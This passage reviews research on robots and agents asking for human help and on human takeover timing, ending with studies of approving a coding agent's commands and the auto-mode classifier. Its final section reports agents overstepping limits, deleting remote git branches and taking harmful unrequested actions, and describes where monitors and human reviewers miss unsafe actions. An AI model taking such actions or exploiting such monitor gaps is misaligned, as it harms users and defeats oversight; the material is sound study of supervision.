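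AIM's reported improvement over ThriftyDAgger is 40% in takeover cost and learning efficiency. The success rates after about 2,000 steps of expert help are consistent with that figure, at 82% for AIM and 58% for ThriftyDAgger, compared with 84% for the expert. Experts controlled the car for a similar share of training steps under both methods (24% and 21%), which suggests that AIM's requests were better timed rather than less frequent. In a grid-navigation task, AIM did need less help, reaching 63% success with about 400 expert steps, while ThriftyDAgger reached 42% with 2,000.

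The expert in these tests was another neural network, not a person. In the first two runs, it intervened whenever its action differed enough from the agent's. Human supervisors overlook things, react late and don't decide by comparing two steering angles, so AIM would have to learn from much less regular interventions.

It would also learn her omissions, like the blind-spot model described earlier. If nobody has ever taken over because of a pedestrian between parked cars, no such scene has a target of +1, and the network can only extrapolate from other scenes.

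### Scoring progress with a separate model

A model separate from the policy can also request help. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a general-purpose model that receives the camera images and a written instruction and estimates how far the task has advanced, from 0 to 1. The program then checks the last 75 scores for sudden drops, such as when the robot lets go of a cup, and the last 225 for stalls, such as when the robot repeatedly fails to grasp the cup.

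To measure the trend, the program computes the Spearman rank correlation ρ between the scores and time. A steady rise gives 1, a steady fall gives −1, and no trend gives about 0. The robot requests help if

(ρ_short < −0.9 and drop ≥ 0.05) or ρ_long < 0

The condition on the size of the drop prevents tiny fluctuations from triggering a request.

The method's best balanced accuracy was at least 0.96 on each of four simulated household tasks, higher than that of any competing method. Requests for help came later at more accurate settings. In failed runs, the average request came 18% to 22% of the way through the maximum running time at settings that reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80, and 30% to 45% of the way through at settings that reached 0.95.

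Li and colleagues then used one fixed setting on a real robot arm, with a person taking over by remote control. The table shows how often the policy succeeded on its own before and after two rounds of corrections. Diff-DAgger is an earlier method that uses a policy's prediction error to measure uncertainty.

| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
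| Stack two blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Move bread from a toaster to a bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Take a towel and a screwdriver out of a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Each figure is based on 20 runs, so a single run changes it by five percentage points. Still, Reward-DAgger improved the policy on all four tasks without being adjusted for each one, and it rarely interrupted successful runs.

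Because the progress model works from the images themselves, it can distinguish situations that the policy's features merge. However, its score drops or stalls only after something has gone wrong, and Li and colleagues call their own method "reactive rather than preemptive". A robot can often pick up a cup it has dropped, but if a car were driving towards the woman, the score would keep rising until the car hit her, because it would be making steady progress to its destination.

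### Choosing between acting, asking and handing over

Sometimes a robot needs a person to answer a question, not take over. If someone tells a robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, the robot may be able to do it but need to know whether the person is left-handed. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) built a system that distinguishes unclear instructions from a lack of ability.

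The policy generates ten possible action sequences. A learned model of the world predicts what the camera would show after each one, and a vision-language model describes the predictions. A second model then gives each distinct description, and the option "none of the above", a probability of being the right answer to the instruction.

Such models are often overconfident, so Yuan and colleagues calibrate the probabilities with *conformal prediction*. This method uses cases with known answers to find a cutoff that will keep the right answers in a chosen share of new cases. They collected 80 cases and scored each one as 1 minus the lowest probability the model gave to any correct answer. For a target of 85%, the cutoff q is the 69th smallest of the 80 scores. The robot then keeps every answer with a probability of at least 1 − q, which is 20% if q is 0.8.

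What happens next depends on the answers that remain:

- If only one action sequence remains, the robot carries it out.
- If several answers remain, it asks the person a question.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it requests a takeover.

In a task where the robot placed a cup in one of two bins, people intervened during 6% of its steps, compared with 16% under EnsembleDAgger and 10% when people decided for themselves when to intervene. In a block-insertion task, the figures were 5%, 26% and 6%. A spoken or written question counted as one step, since answering it takes much less effort than moving the arm.

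The guarantee applies only if new cases come from the same distribution as the 80 calibration cases. Yuan and colleagues also assume that the predicted images and their descriptions are correct. If the world model's training data included no pedestrians between parked cars, it might predict an empty road, and every later step would rely on that mistake. The 85% is also an average, so a type of situation that makes up one case in a thousand could go wrong every time without breaking the guarantee.

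### Detectors for large robot policies

Researchers have mostly built separate failure detectors for vision-language-action models. *SAFE* (2025) trains a detector on the policy's internal features from successful and failed runs, and sets its threshold with conformal prediction. Of the methods tested, it had the best trade-off between accuracy and speed of detection.

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) does not need recorded failures. It checks whether the policy's features deviate from those in its training data, and whether successive plans for the same moment agree. It can therefore miss a policy that fails consistently, such as by confidently stopping or ignoring an instruction. Another example would probably be a car that keeps its speed towards the woman while each new plan matches the last.

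How early a detector responds depends partly on its training examples. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that features recorded after a failure teach a detector to recognise runs that have already failed instead of runs that are about to fail. They used a language model to mark when each failure in their recordings became apparent, and trained their detector, VLA-TuG, only on the part of the recording before that moment.

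Researchers measured the share of failures that VLA-TuG and a version of SAFE caught by the time the failures became apparent, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. On simulated tasks that required a skill absent from training, VLA-TuG caught 39% and SAFE caught 30%. On a real robot doing unfamiliar tasks, the two were nearly equal at about 26% and 25%. In both settings, VLA-TuG gave no timely warning of more than half the failures.

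Podolinsky and colleagues also address a gap in earlier guarantees, which usually limit only false alarms and so can be met by a detector that never sends an alarm. In VLA-TuG, the user sets both a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures to catch in time. The calibration program then searches for a threshold that meets both with 90% confidence, and returns none if it can't find one.

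The method returned no threshold for the detector in 4 to 7 of 14 test runs, depending on the targets. When it did return one, the threshold met both targets every time on new runs of familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, where a supervisor most needs the guarantee, it met the false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of cases and the detection target in 57% to 90%.

### No consistent winner

Danesh and colleagues used a benchmark called YRC-Bench to compare 23 methods in 19 environments, training and testing more than 2,600 decision rules. Each request for help reduced the reward by an amount they varied from zero to about the average reward for one action. No method came first in more than 3 environments. Simple scores based on the policy's action probabilities did significantly better than an anomaly detector in 10 environments.

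One possible explanation is that developers choose thresholds without knowing the conditions of use. To deal with this, Danesh and colleagues trained a deliberately weak version of the policy on a few tasks, used the full policy as a stand-in for the expert, and picked the threshold that worked best for this pair. Methods with a threshold chosen this way came first in 14 environments. Choosing the threshold under the real test conditions usually improved the results only slightly.

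Results improved much more when the researchers replaced the rule itself with a controller they had trained on the test conditions, and the gain was substantial in 10 of the 19 environments. Danesh and colleagues conclude that current rules are too simple, since most compare one score with one threshold. The controller's performance is only an upper bound, but it shows that much better timing was possible with the same expert. The experts were programs that were always available and never tired.

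### Why most requests would be needless

Even an accurate detector can send mostly needless requests for help when danger is rare. Suppose 1 step in 1,000 requires a person's help, and a detector catches 90% of these steps but also sends false alarms on 5% of the others. In 100,000 steps, it catches 90 of the 100 that require help and sends 4,995 requests during the other 99,900. Only 90 of its 5,085 requests, or 1.8%, are warranted.

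In general, if π is the share of steps that are critical, the warranted share of requests is

π · detection rate / [π · detection rate + (1 − π) · false-alarm rate]

The false-alarm rate in this example would have to fall from 5% to 0.09% for half the requests to be warranted. At ten decisions a second, a 5% rate means a false request about every two seconds. In practice, alarms tend to cluster, so a designer could merge neighbouring ones into one request, but the supervisor would still get many more false requests than warranted ones.

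Podolinsky and colleagues apply the same formula to whole runs instead of single steps. They calculate that at least 58% to 71% of their detector's alarms should be real, depending on the chosen targets. Those figures are far higher mainly because failed runs were common in their data. If a detector with the same error rates monitored a robot that rarely fails, a much smaller share of its alarms would be real.

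Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The table shows three hypothetical settings of one detector, again for 100,000 steps, of which 100 are critical.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Critical steps missed | Needless requests | Requests that are warranted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 60% | 0.5% | 40 | about 500 | 10.7% |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | 10 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
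| Low | 99% | 20% | 1 | 19,980 | 0.5% |

Moving from the high threshold to the medium one catches 30 more critical steps and adds about 150 needless requests for each one. Moving from medium to low catches 9 more and adds about 1,665 needless requests for each. Whether lowering the threshold is worthwhile depends on how bad a miss is compared with an interruption.

Interruptions measurably affect people's performance. Hoque and colleagues asked ten participants to help three simulated robots while playing a memory game that required concentration. With SafeDAgger, an earlier rule, the robots requested help 22 times on average, participants found 18 pairs of cards, and the robots completed 3 tasks. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots made 8 requests, participants found 33 pairs, and the robots completed 9 tasks. When the robots made no requests and participants had to watch all three and decide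 when to step in, the robots completed only 5 tasks, even though participants had no game to play.

### When acting on an alarm costs more than it saves

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robots do better when someone acts on their alarms. The researchers saved a simulated robot's state at many points in each run, then returned to those points and tried different responses, simulating 128,340 continuations in all.

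One of their monitors sends an alarm when the robot's hand has hardly moved for some time, much like Reward-DAgger's test for stalls. With a policy that failed in 13.7% of its runs, this monitor caught 88% of the failures and sent false alarms in 7.25% of the successful runs. By the formula above, about two-thirds of its alarms were real. Stopping and restarting the robot at every alarm was still worse than ignoring them all.

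The cost model explains why. It uses one restart as its unit and values the time of a typical successful run at a tenth of a restart. The monitor's alarms came on average at step 133 of 220, so stopping a failing run saved 87 steps, worth about 0.09 restarts. A false alarm cost about 1.24 restarts, because the robot had to start again on a task it would have finished. The highest false-alarm rate at which the monitor breaks even is

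(failed runs / successful runs) · average saving per failed run / cost of a false alarm

With these figures it is 0.159 · 0.079 / 1.24, or about 1%. Even for a detector that recognised every failing run at the first step, false alarms would be acceptable in only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs, depending on the policy and when the false alarms came.

Standard accuracy and timing measures favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but acting on the alarms was clearly better than never intervening in none of 15. These measures were misleading partly because every failed run lasted until the time limit, so counting the steps in a completed run separated failures from successes perfectly. False-alarm rates were also higher than intended. One detector modelled on SAFE, with a threshold meant to give 5%, averaged 26.5% on new data.

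Alarms also tended to come too late. Only 14 of 66 failed runs had any point from which the robot, left alone, would still have had a good chance of success. A simple scripted recovery, in which the robot paused and pulled back its arm before continuing, raised this to 34. In those runs, the last good moment to act was typically around step 64, long before the monitor's average alarm. A skilled person could probably rescue the robot later than this script could. The CoinRun agent described earlier also mostly asked for help too late, after it had passed the coin.

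Despite these results, robots may still need to ask for help in some cases. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues weakened the policy so that it failed more often, acting on the SAFE-style detector's alarms was better than ignoring them in three of six tests. All the failures in their study only wasted time, but in other settings a missed failure could injure someone. Park and colleagues give the example of a robot arm moving off course towards people nearby.

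The comparison can be very different for a car. With 1 critical step in 1,000, a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, taking over at every request is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 56 times as bad as a needless takeover, and hitting a pedestrian clearly is. But if the detector's input is the same whether the woman is there or the road is empty, the required ratio rises to 999, the same as for taking control at random moments.

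## When the person must act without being asked

If the policy computes the same numbers with the woman between the parked cars as without her, the car won't ask for help, and the passenger has to take over unprompted. The advice to take control at once assumes that she recognises the danger and acts before it is too late. She succeeds only if

time from first visible cue to point of no return > time to notice + time to decide + time to act

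The *point of no return* is the last moment when the best available response would still prevent the harm. If braking is the only option, that moment comes when the distance to the obstacle equals the stopping distance.

### What two seconds cost

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, a system in which a person watches a robot arm and takes over by remote control. The operator took about 2 seconds on average to react to an undesired behaviour, and the robot carried out about 15 more actions in that time. Each task had only one operator, so other people could easily be faster or slower. The delay did little harm in these tasks, which included fitting gears onto shafts and packing coffee pods. A robot that starts to misplace a gear can usually try again, and the person and robot together completed the task every time.

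A two-second delay matters far more in a car. At 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour), the car travels 60 metres before the driver responds. It then needs about 64 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, so the driver has to see the obstacle from at least 124 metres away.

In town the car is slower, but hazards appear much closer. Suppose again that the woman steps out 40 metres ahead of a car, this time travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. The last moment to avoid hitting her comes 1.9 seconds later, when the car is about 14 metres away.

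| Delay before the passenger brakes | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 1 second | The car stops 12 metres short |
| 1.5 seconds | The car stops 5 metres short |
| 2 seconds | The car hits the woman at 17 km/h |
| 2.5 seconds | The car hits her at 39 km/h |
| 3 seconds | The car hits her at 50 km/h |

A 2-second reaction is slightly too slow to prevent the collision here, but it makes it much less severe. The 2 seconds was an average, so some reactions took longer.

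The times in the table are also measured from the moment the woman appears. A passenger who trusts the car might wait to see whether it brakes, and react only when it fails to slow down. Suppose the car normally brakes for pedestrians at a gentle 3 metres per second squared. It would then start braking 32 metres from the woman, a distance it reaches 0.6 seconds after she steps out. That leaves 1.3 seconds until the point of no return. At 30 metres per second, the same calculation gives 2.9 seconds, as long as the obstacle is visible from 150 metres away.

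On a motorway, the passenger may have time to wait for evidence that the car has missed something, but in town she probably doesn't. She would have to take over before the car has done anything unusual, based only on what she already knows about the policy.

The delay also makes it harder to learn from takeovers, because the policy went wrong some time before the person stepped in. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) models the supervisor as an emergency stop that triggers with probability φ(s, a), based only on the current state and action. Human reaction delay doesn't fit this model, since a person who stops the robot late is responding to an earlier action. Liu and colleagues allow for the delay by giving the 15 robot actions before each takeover no weight in training.

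### What she expects the car to do

How quickly the passenger decides depends on what she thinks the car is about to do. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) express this as a formula in *MILE*. Their example is a household robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. Someone watching will probably step in, because she expects the robot to hit the jar and break it. She is less likely to do so if the jar is plastic, because less is at stake. Either way, she has to decide before she sees the robot's next action, since a robot can't check every movement with her first.

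If her own choice in state s would be action a, the probability that she steps in is

Φ( Q(s, a) − expected Q(s, a′) − c )

Q(s, a) is the value of her own action. The expected value is an average over the actions a′ she believes the robot might take, and c is the effort of taking over. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the expression in brackets into a probability, which is 50% when the expression is 0, about 98% when it is 2 and about 2% when it is −2.

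With the woman in the road, braking is worth 0 and keeping speed is worth −100. Let b be the passenger's estimate of the chance that the car will keep its speed. The passenger then expects the car's action to be worth −100b, so the expression in brackets is 100b − c. If c is 5, the passenger steps in half the time when b is 5%, nearly always when it is 7%, and hardly ever when it is 3%.

This is much like the earlier rule that taking control is worthwhile when q · L > c, but with her belief b in place of q, the true chance that the policy acts wrongly. If her car has stopped for every pedestrian so far, she might put b at 1%. According to the formula, she will then almost certainly do nothing, even if q is 100%.

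She will change her mind when the car fails to brake, but this takes time. Suppose that when the car is going to brake, it starts no more than half a second after its usual point nine times out of ten. If it hasn't started by then, Bayes' rule raises b from 1% to about 9%. That is enough to make her act, but she has only 0.8 seconds left before the point of no return. If b had started at 0.1%, it would have risen only to 1%, and she would still be waiting.

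An inaccurate mental model of the policy therefore delays her, and the more she trusts the car, the longer the delay. This follows from the formula and some invented numbers, and was not measured in this study. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people have an accurate mental model of the robot and leave the effect of inaccurate ones to later research.

Their program doesn't need to be given the action values. If a person picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q), the difference between two actions' values equals the difference between their log probabilities. The program can therefore estimate both the person's policy and her picture of the robot from recordings of when she stepped in and what she did.

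In a test, ten people supervised a robot arm that had to put an octagonal block through the matching hole in a box. The formula predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always predicting that the person would do nothing. But the participants had first watched three of the robot's attempts and knew it was bad at the task, which is very different from supervising a car that has never made a mistake.

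Test-track experiments suggest that a wrong expectation can stop people from acting at all. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) describes a study by Victor and colleagues (2018) in which drivers supervised a car that controlled its own steering and speed. The car in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary garbage bag or inflatable car that the system did not detect, and 28% of the drivers crashed into it. Those drivers had all reported high trust that the car would act, and said they had expected it to avoid the object.

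Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019) add in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns* (NDRTs are non-driving-related tasks) that these drivers crashed with their eyes on the object, even though they had received detailed instructions about the system. In Pipkorn's own experiment with a similar event, a third of the drivers crashed.

These results are a serious problem for the advice to take control at once. The drivers were looking at the obstacle and presumably knew that a car shouldn't hit it, but they misjudged what the car would do. A supervisor can therefore recognise a critical state and still not act, because she doesn't realise that the policy has missed it.

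### Waiting for the machine to get stuck

Korkmaz and Bıyık's formula uses only the current moment, but people also seem to react to how things have been going. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, supervise a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks that involved picking up, placing and assembling objects. The study produced 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task and used its value estimates to judge the actions.

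If people stepped in because the robot's current action was bad, that action should have been worth clearly less, relative to the best one available, when they took over than when they didn't. In fact, the ratio of the two values was nearly the same in both cases. The clearer difference was in progress over the last k steps:

progress = V\*(sₜ) − V\*(sₜ₋ₖ)

V\*(s) is the value of a state if the robot acts as well as possible from there on. People tended to take over after a period in which this value had levelled off or fallen.

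The researchers turned this into a simple model in which a person steps in with one probability if progress is below a threshold and with another otherwise. They compared the model with two alternatives on data they had set aside.

| Prediction rule | Predicted moments that were correct | Real intervention moments it predicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random, at the human rate | 8% | 8% |
| The robot's current action is poor | 11% | 45% |
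| Progress has stalled | 18% | 61% |

Stalled progress was the best of the three predictors, but it was wrong more than four times out of five when it predicted an intervention. The model evidently omits much of what makes people step in.

The participants' task may also partly explain the result. Teegavarapu and colleagues write that participants stepped in when they judged the robot's behaviour unsuccessful or its progress insufficient. If the instructions used similar words, they would have encouraged people to wait until the robot stalled.

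The study also does not refute Korkmaz and Bıyık's formula, because it evaluated the robot's real actions, while the formula depends on what the person expects the robot to do. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model leaves out timing. For example, a person might allow a recoverable failure before taking over.

Waiting for a stall is reasonable when a robot arm is fumbling with a can, because the delay wastes only a little time. Waiting would be much riskier with a danger that causes no stall. Teegavarapu and colleagues didn't study such dangers, so this is an inference from their findings. A car approaching the woman makes steady progress, and V\* falls sharply only at the point of no return, so a supervisor who waited for that drop would always be too late.

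Drivers routinely foresee collisions. But a person who has spent hours stepping in whenever a machine gets stuck may come to treat smooth progress as a sign that all is well, and a car that hasn't detected the woman in its path also moves smoothly.

### How good the corrections are

After taking over, the person still has to do better than the machine. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each action by dividing the number of steps needed to finish the task after that action by the number needed after the best action. The best action scores 1, and worse actions score higher. The actions people took during interventions averaged 3.16, compared with 1.91 for actions in ordinary human demonstrations.

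Whole interventions were often unhelpful too. In 83% of them the robot progressed more slowly than it would have under an expert, and in 30% it moved further from the goal. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

These figures may make people look worse than they were. All the scores depend on the reference policy's value estimates. A task can also have several good solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right, and Teegavarapu and colleagues think people and the robot's final policy often differed for this reason. The participants also controlled the arm with a 3D mouse while watching two camera views, which is probably harder than reaching for a brake pedal.

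Still, the rule for taking control should allow for the person's own mistakes. Let r be the chance that she acts wrongly after taking over, with the same loss L. Taking control is then worthwhile when

(q − r) · L > c

With L at 100 and c at 5, a passenger who has a 3% chance of getting it wrong should take over when q is above 8%, instead of 5%. Braking is simple, so r should be small for the passenger if she acts early enough. For someone guiding a peg into a tight hole by remote control, r could be larger than q, and it would then be better to leave the robot alone, or to stop it if stopping is safe.

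### Silent failures in driving simulators

A *silent failure* is an automation failure that occurs without alerting the person in charge. Several simulator studies have measured how quickly drivers respond to one.

Louw and colleagues tested 30 drivers in a moving simulator. The car drove itself at 70 miles an hour in the middle lane of a motorway, and sometimes the automation switched off and turned the steering wheel by a barely noticeable 0.2 degrees. No alarm sounded, but a dashboard display showed that the automation was no longer engaged. Each driver experienced 12 failures, making 360 in all. In half of them, the driver only had to watch the road and read words on roadside signs. In the other half, the driver also played a touchscreen game that involved finding an upward-pointing arrow.

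The drivers noticed every failure and took over, but their speed varied.

| Condition | Average time to take over | Distance covered at 70 mph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watching the road | 1.49 s | 47 m |
| Also playing the game | 2.18 s | 68 m |
| Curved road | 1.52 s | 48 m |
| Straight road | 2.41 s | 75 m |
| First failure of a series | 2.21 s | 69 m |
| Third failure of a series | 1.57 s | 49 m |

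(The text of the paper attaches the first two times to the wrong conditions, but it is clear that the game slowed drivers down.)

The centre of the car left its lane in 50 of the 356 cases with usable data. Drivers were playing the game in 35 of these cases and not in the other 15. Thirty-two happened on curves, even though drivers responded faster there. A car on a curve starts leaving its lane as soon as it stops turning. This makes the failure easier to notice but leaves less time to correct it, so even a fast reaction can come too late.

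In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020), twenty people supervised a simulated car as it drove round a bend at 18 miles an hour. In each trial the car began to turn slightly too much or too little. The failure had 28 versions, and if the driver did nothing, the car would have left the road after about 2 seconds in the most severe and nearly 20 seconds in the mildest. In half of the trials, the driver also did a memory task that involved listening for certain letters.

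The researchers measured the safety margin, meaning the time left before the car would have crossed the edge of the road when the driver took over. Without the memory task, the average margin in seconds was

margin = 0.33 + 0.36 · time available

For each extra second drivers had before the car would leave the road, they responded 0.64 seconds later, so the margin grew by only 0.36 seconds.

| Time available | Average time to take over | Average margin |
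| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 s | 0.95 s | 1.05 s |
| 4 s | 2.23 s | 1.77 s |
| 8 s | 4.79 s | 3.21 s |

The right-hand side of the timing condition therefore shrinks in an emergency and grows when the problem develops slowly, rather than staying fixed at 2 seconds. Mole and colleagues suggest that drivers may add up the error they see over time and act when the total is large enough. Drivers would then take longer to respond to a small drift than to a large one. If so, the woman between the parked cars is a particularly difficult case, because the car stays in the middle of its lane and the passenger sees no error to add up until it should already have braked.

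Drivers in this study almost always took over in time, and the car left the road after a takeover in only 0.25% of trials. To estimate what would happen with other drivers, Mole and colleagues counted a takeover as too late if it came less than half a second before the car would leave the road. For a failure that would take the car off the road in 2 seconds, their model predicts that 1.3% of attempts come too late, or 4.4% with the memory task. The task reduced the average margin by only about 0.1 seconds, but it also made responses more variable, and the slowest responses cause the accidents.

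About 61% of the variation in the predictions came from differences among the same person's responses, and about 35% from differences between people. Choosing only drivers who are fast on average would therefore leave most of the variation.

The predictions also depend on whether drivers expect a failure. Drivers in these experiments knew that failures were coming, and Mole and colleagues cite an estimate that people who don't expect a takeover are about 1 second slower. They considered a car that stops turning at a typical bend and drives straight on. It would leave its lane in 1.6 seconds on a rural road and 2.7 seconds on a motorway. With 1 second of extra delay, more than 75% of such failures would end with the car outside its lane.

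The simulator drivers noticed nearly everything, while more than a quarter of the test-track drivers crashed, probably in large part because the simulator drivers were waiting for the automation to fail. They could also tell something was wrong when the car drifted, whereas the cars on the test track kept driving normally towards the object. The passenger who trusts her car is more like the test-track drivers in both respects.

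### Hands on the wheel and displays on the windscreen

Pipkorn tested on the test track whether supervising drivers act sooner when they are required to keep their hands on the wheel. Drivers with and without the requirement responded similarly and crashed equally often. This makes sense if the delay came from deciding rather than from moving, because a driver who believes the car will avoid an object has no reason to turn the wheel, even if her hands are already on it.

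In a second experiment, drivers received a takeover alert from the car shortly before the hazard became visible, and none of them crashed. The two results aren't directly comparable because the second experiment used a more advanced type of automation. Also, a car that has missed the danger can't give such an alert.

A display could help with the decision by showing the supervisor what the car has and hasn't noticed. Wang, Yan and colleagues, in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested this with 48 drivers in a simulator. Each driver encountered six hazards that the car failed to handle, without any warning. One was a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a parked vehicle, almost exactly the situation of the woman between the parked cars. The drivers were divided evenly between four versions of a simulated windscreen display:

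- no extra information
- coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected
- a green line showing the car's planned path, with its stopping zone shaded
- both the boxes and the path

When the car missed a hazard, the display left out its box, drew a path that ran into it, or both.

Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events in the published figures, although 48 drivers with six events each would make 288. The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether they took over (p = 0.2), but it did affect how they later rated their own awareness of the situation. The overall average rating was 5.2 and the highest rating was 7. Ratings were 0.61 points higher with the boxes than without a display. They were also 0.45 points higher with the boxes alone than with the boxes and path together, perhaps because the combined display was too cluttered.

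Wang and colleagues then used a statistical model to separate each display's effect into an indirect part, which works through awareness, and a direct part. All three displays had a significant indirect effect on takeovers, because they raised reported awareness and drivers who reported more awareness took over more often. This effect was largest for the boxes. The direct effects were not significant. Only the boxes had a significant indirect effect on how early drivers took over.

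This evidence is weaker than it may sound because drivers rated their awareness after each event, and a successful takeover may have led them to rate themselves higher. Only 12 drivers used each display, and the researchers calculated that they had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display, so they could easily have missed a real benefit.

The study's definition of success was generous too. The simulator paused as soon as a driver braked or steered, and the researchers didn't analyse whether the car would have avoided the hazard. On average, drivers intervened 1.1 seconds before the car would have hit it. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car that decelerates at 7 metres per second squared has to start braking about 1 second before impact to stop in time. Some of the takeovers counted as successful may therefore have come too late for the car to stop, although steering might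 have helped.

Drivers took over about 1.1 seconds later when a hazard was hidden at first than when it was in plain view, and about 0.6 seconds later at night than by day. Both differences were significant and large compared with the time available.

More worryingly, showing the planned path raised drivers' trust in the car by 15.5 points compared with no display, and showing the path and boxes together raised it by 20.8 points. The overall average trust score was 46. These drivers were supervising a car that repeatedly drove towards hazards. If extra trust lowers the passenger's estimate b of the chance that the car will fail, a display could make her slower to act even though it gives her better information. The study found no such slowing, but it was too small to rule it out.

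The boxes improved drivers' awareness more than the path did, which is slightly surprising because people tend to overlook omissions such as a missing box. Perhaps boxes around everything else made the pedestrian without one stand out, or perhaps they encouraged drivers to look around more.

Which display is more useful also depends on why the policy fails. If the car hasn't detected the woman, the missing box is a direct clue. If it has detected her but overestimates the value of keeping its speed, the display will draw a box around her, and the passenger may think the car is about to brake. Only the planned path would then show the passenger that it isn't.

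## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

A software agent can stop before each action and wait for approval, so the person supervising it can take as long as she likes to decide. A passenger in a self-driving car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour has only a second or two to notice what the car has missed.

Coding agents often ask a person to approve their actions one at a time. These agents are language models that carry out programming tasks by reading files, editing code and running commands on a person's computer. Until August 2026, Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, asked the person by default to approve or reject a command or file change before it went ahead.

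An agent that needs approval for certain kinds of action stops before taking them, even if it doesn't recognise any danger. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions an agent that misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote git branches, which are lines of work that colleagues often share. An agent making this mistake would be no more likely to ask for help than the car that computes the same numbers whether or not the woman is between the parked cars. But if every command needs approval, the agent has to stop anyway, and the person can refuse before any work is lost.

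The supervisor also doesn't have to work out from examples which states the policy doesn't flag. But she still has to recognise the dangerous action, and the approval request doesn't help her do so, because harmless commands trigger requests far more often than dangerous ones do.

### One dangerous command per person

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people spot dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

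Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The researchers also tested the same commands on the classifier behind *auto mode*, which reviews actions in place of the person. It blocked 937 of them (89%).

It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed 6 that they refused. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
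| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, the expected number of refusals among the 116 commands it missed would be

116 · 143 / 1,053 ≈ 16

The testers refused 6 of these commands (5.2%), compared with 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked. If the mistakes were independent, a number this low would occur less than 1% of the time.

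People were therefore weakest where the classifier also failed, which is where a supervisor is most needed. If each command had required approval from both the classifier and the tester, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is only about 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone.

The length of the session doesn't explain the overlap, because the classifier did equally well early and late in the session. More likely, some commands looked less dangerous than others to both people and the classifier. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands there were. If there were only a few, a single harmless-looking one could account for most of the overlap.

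### Attention over a session

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. *Approval fatigue*, the loss of attention from answering repeated requests, could explain this decline. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Testers who approved everything quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests, which would lower the later refusal rate even if nobody got tired.

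Fatigue also can't be the main reason for the failures, because even early in a session, about five out of six testers approved the dangerous command.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so a perfectly attentive person might approve even more, and the high rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. Anthropic contrasts it with how people respond to the plans Claude presents before starting work, 39% of which they reject. People clearly engage with plans, but they may reject one because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't show that they are better at finding dangers in plans than in individual commands.

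Many users turn off some or all of the permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a request. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests.

### How much weight the study can bear

The study could underestimate how well people approve or reject actions at work. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. They also knew less than a project's owner would about which commands fitted the task. That knowledge should be a person's main advantage over a classifier. In most of the misses Anthropic examined from an earlier version of the classifier, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action.

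The test may also overstate the classifier's accuracy because the planted commands were more clearly dangerous than real ones often are. The earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier version missed 70% of the unsafe actions it evaluated when the user's authorisation was deliberately ambiguous.

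Despite its high block rate, the classifier seems to raise few false alarms. In the earlier tests, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's own use.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to justify making auto mode the default. Its data from real sessions also favour auto mode. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But this wasn't an experiment, and people may prefer manual approval for riskier work, which could explain the difference.

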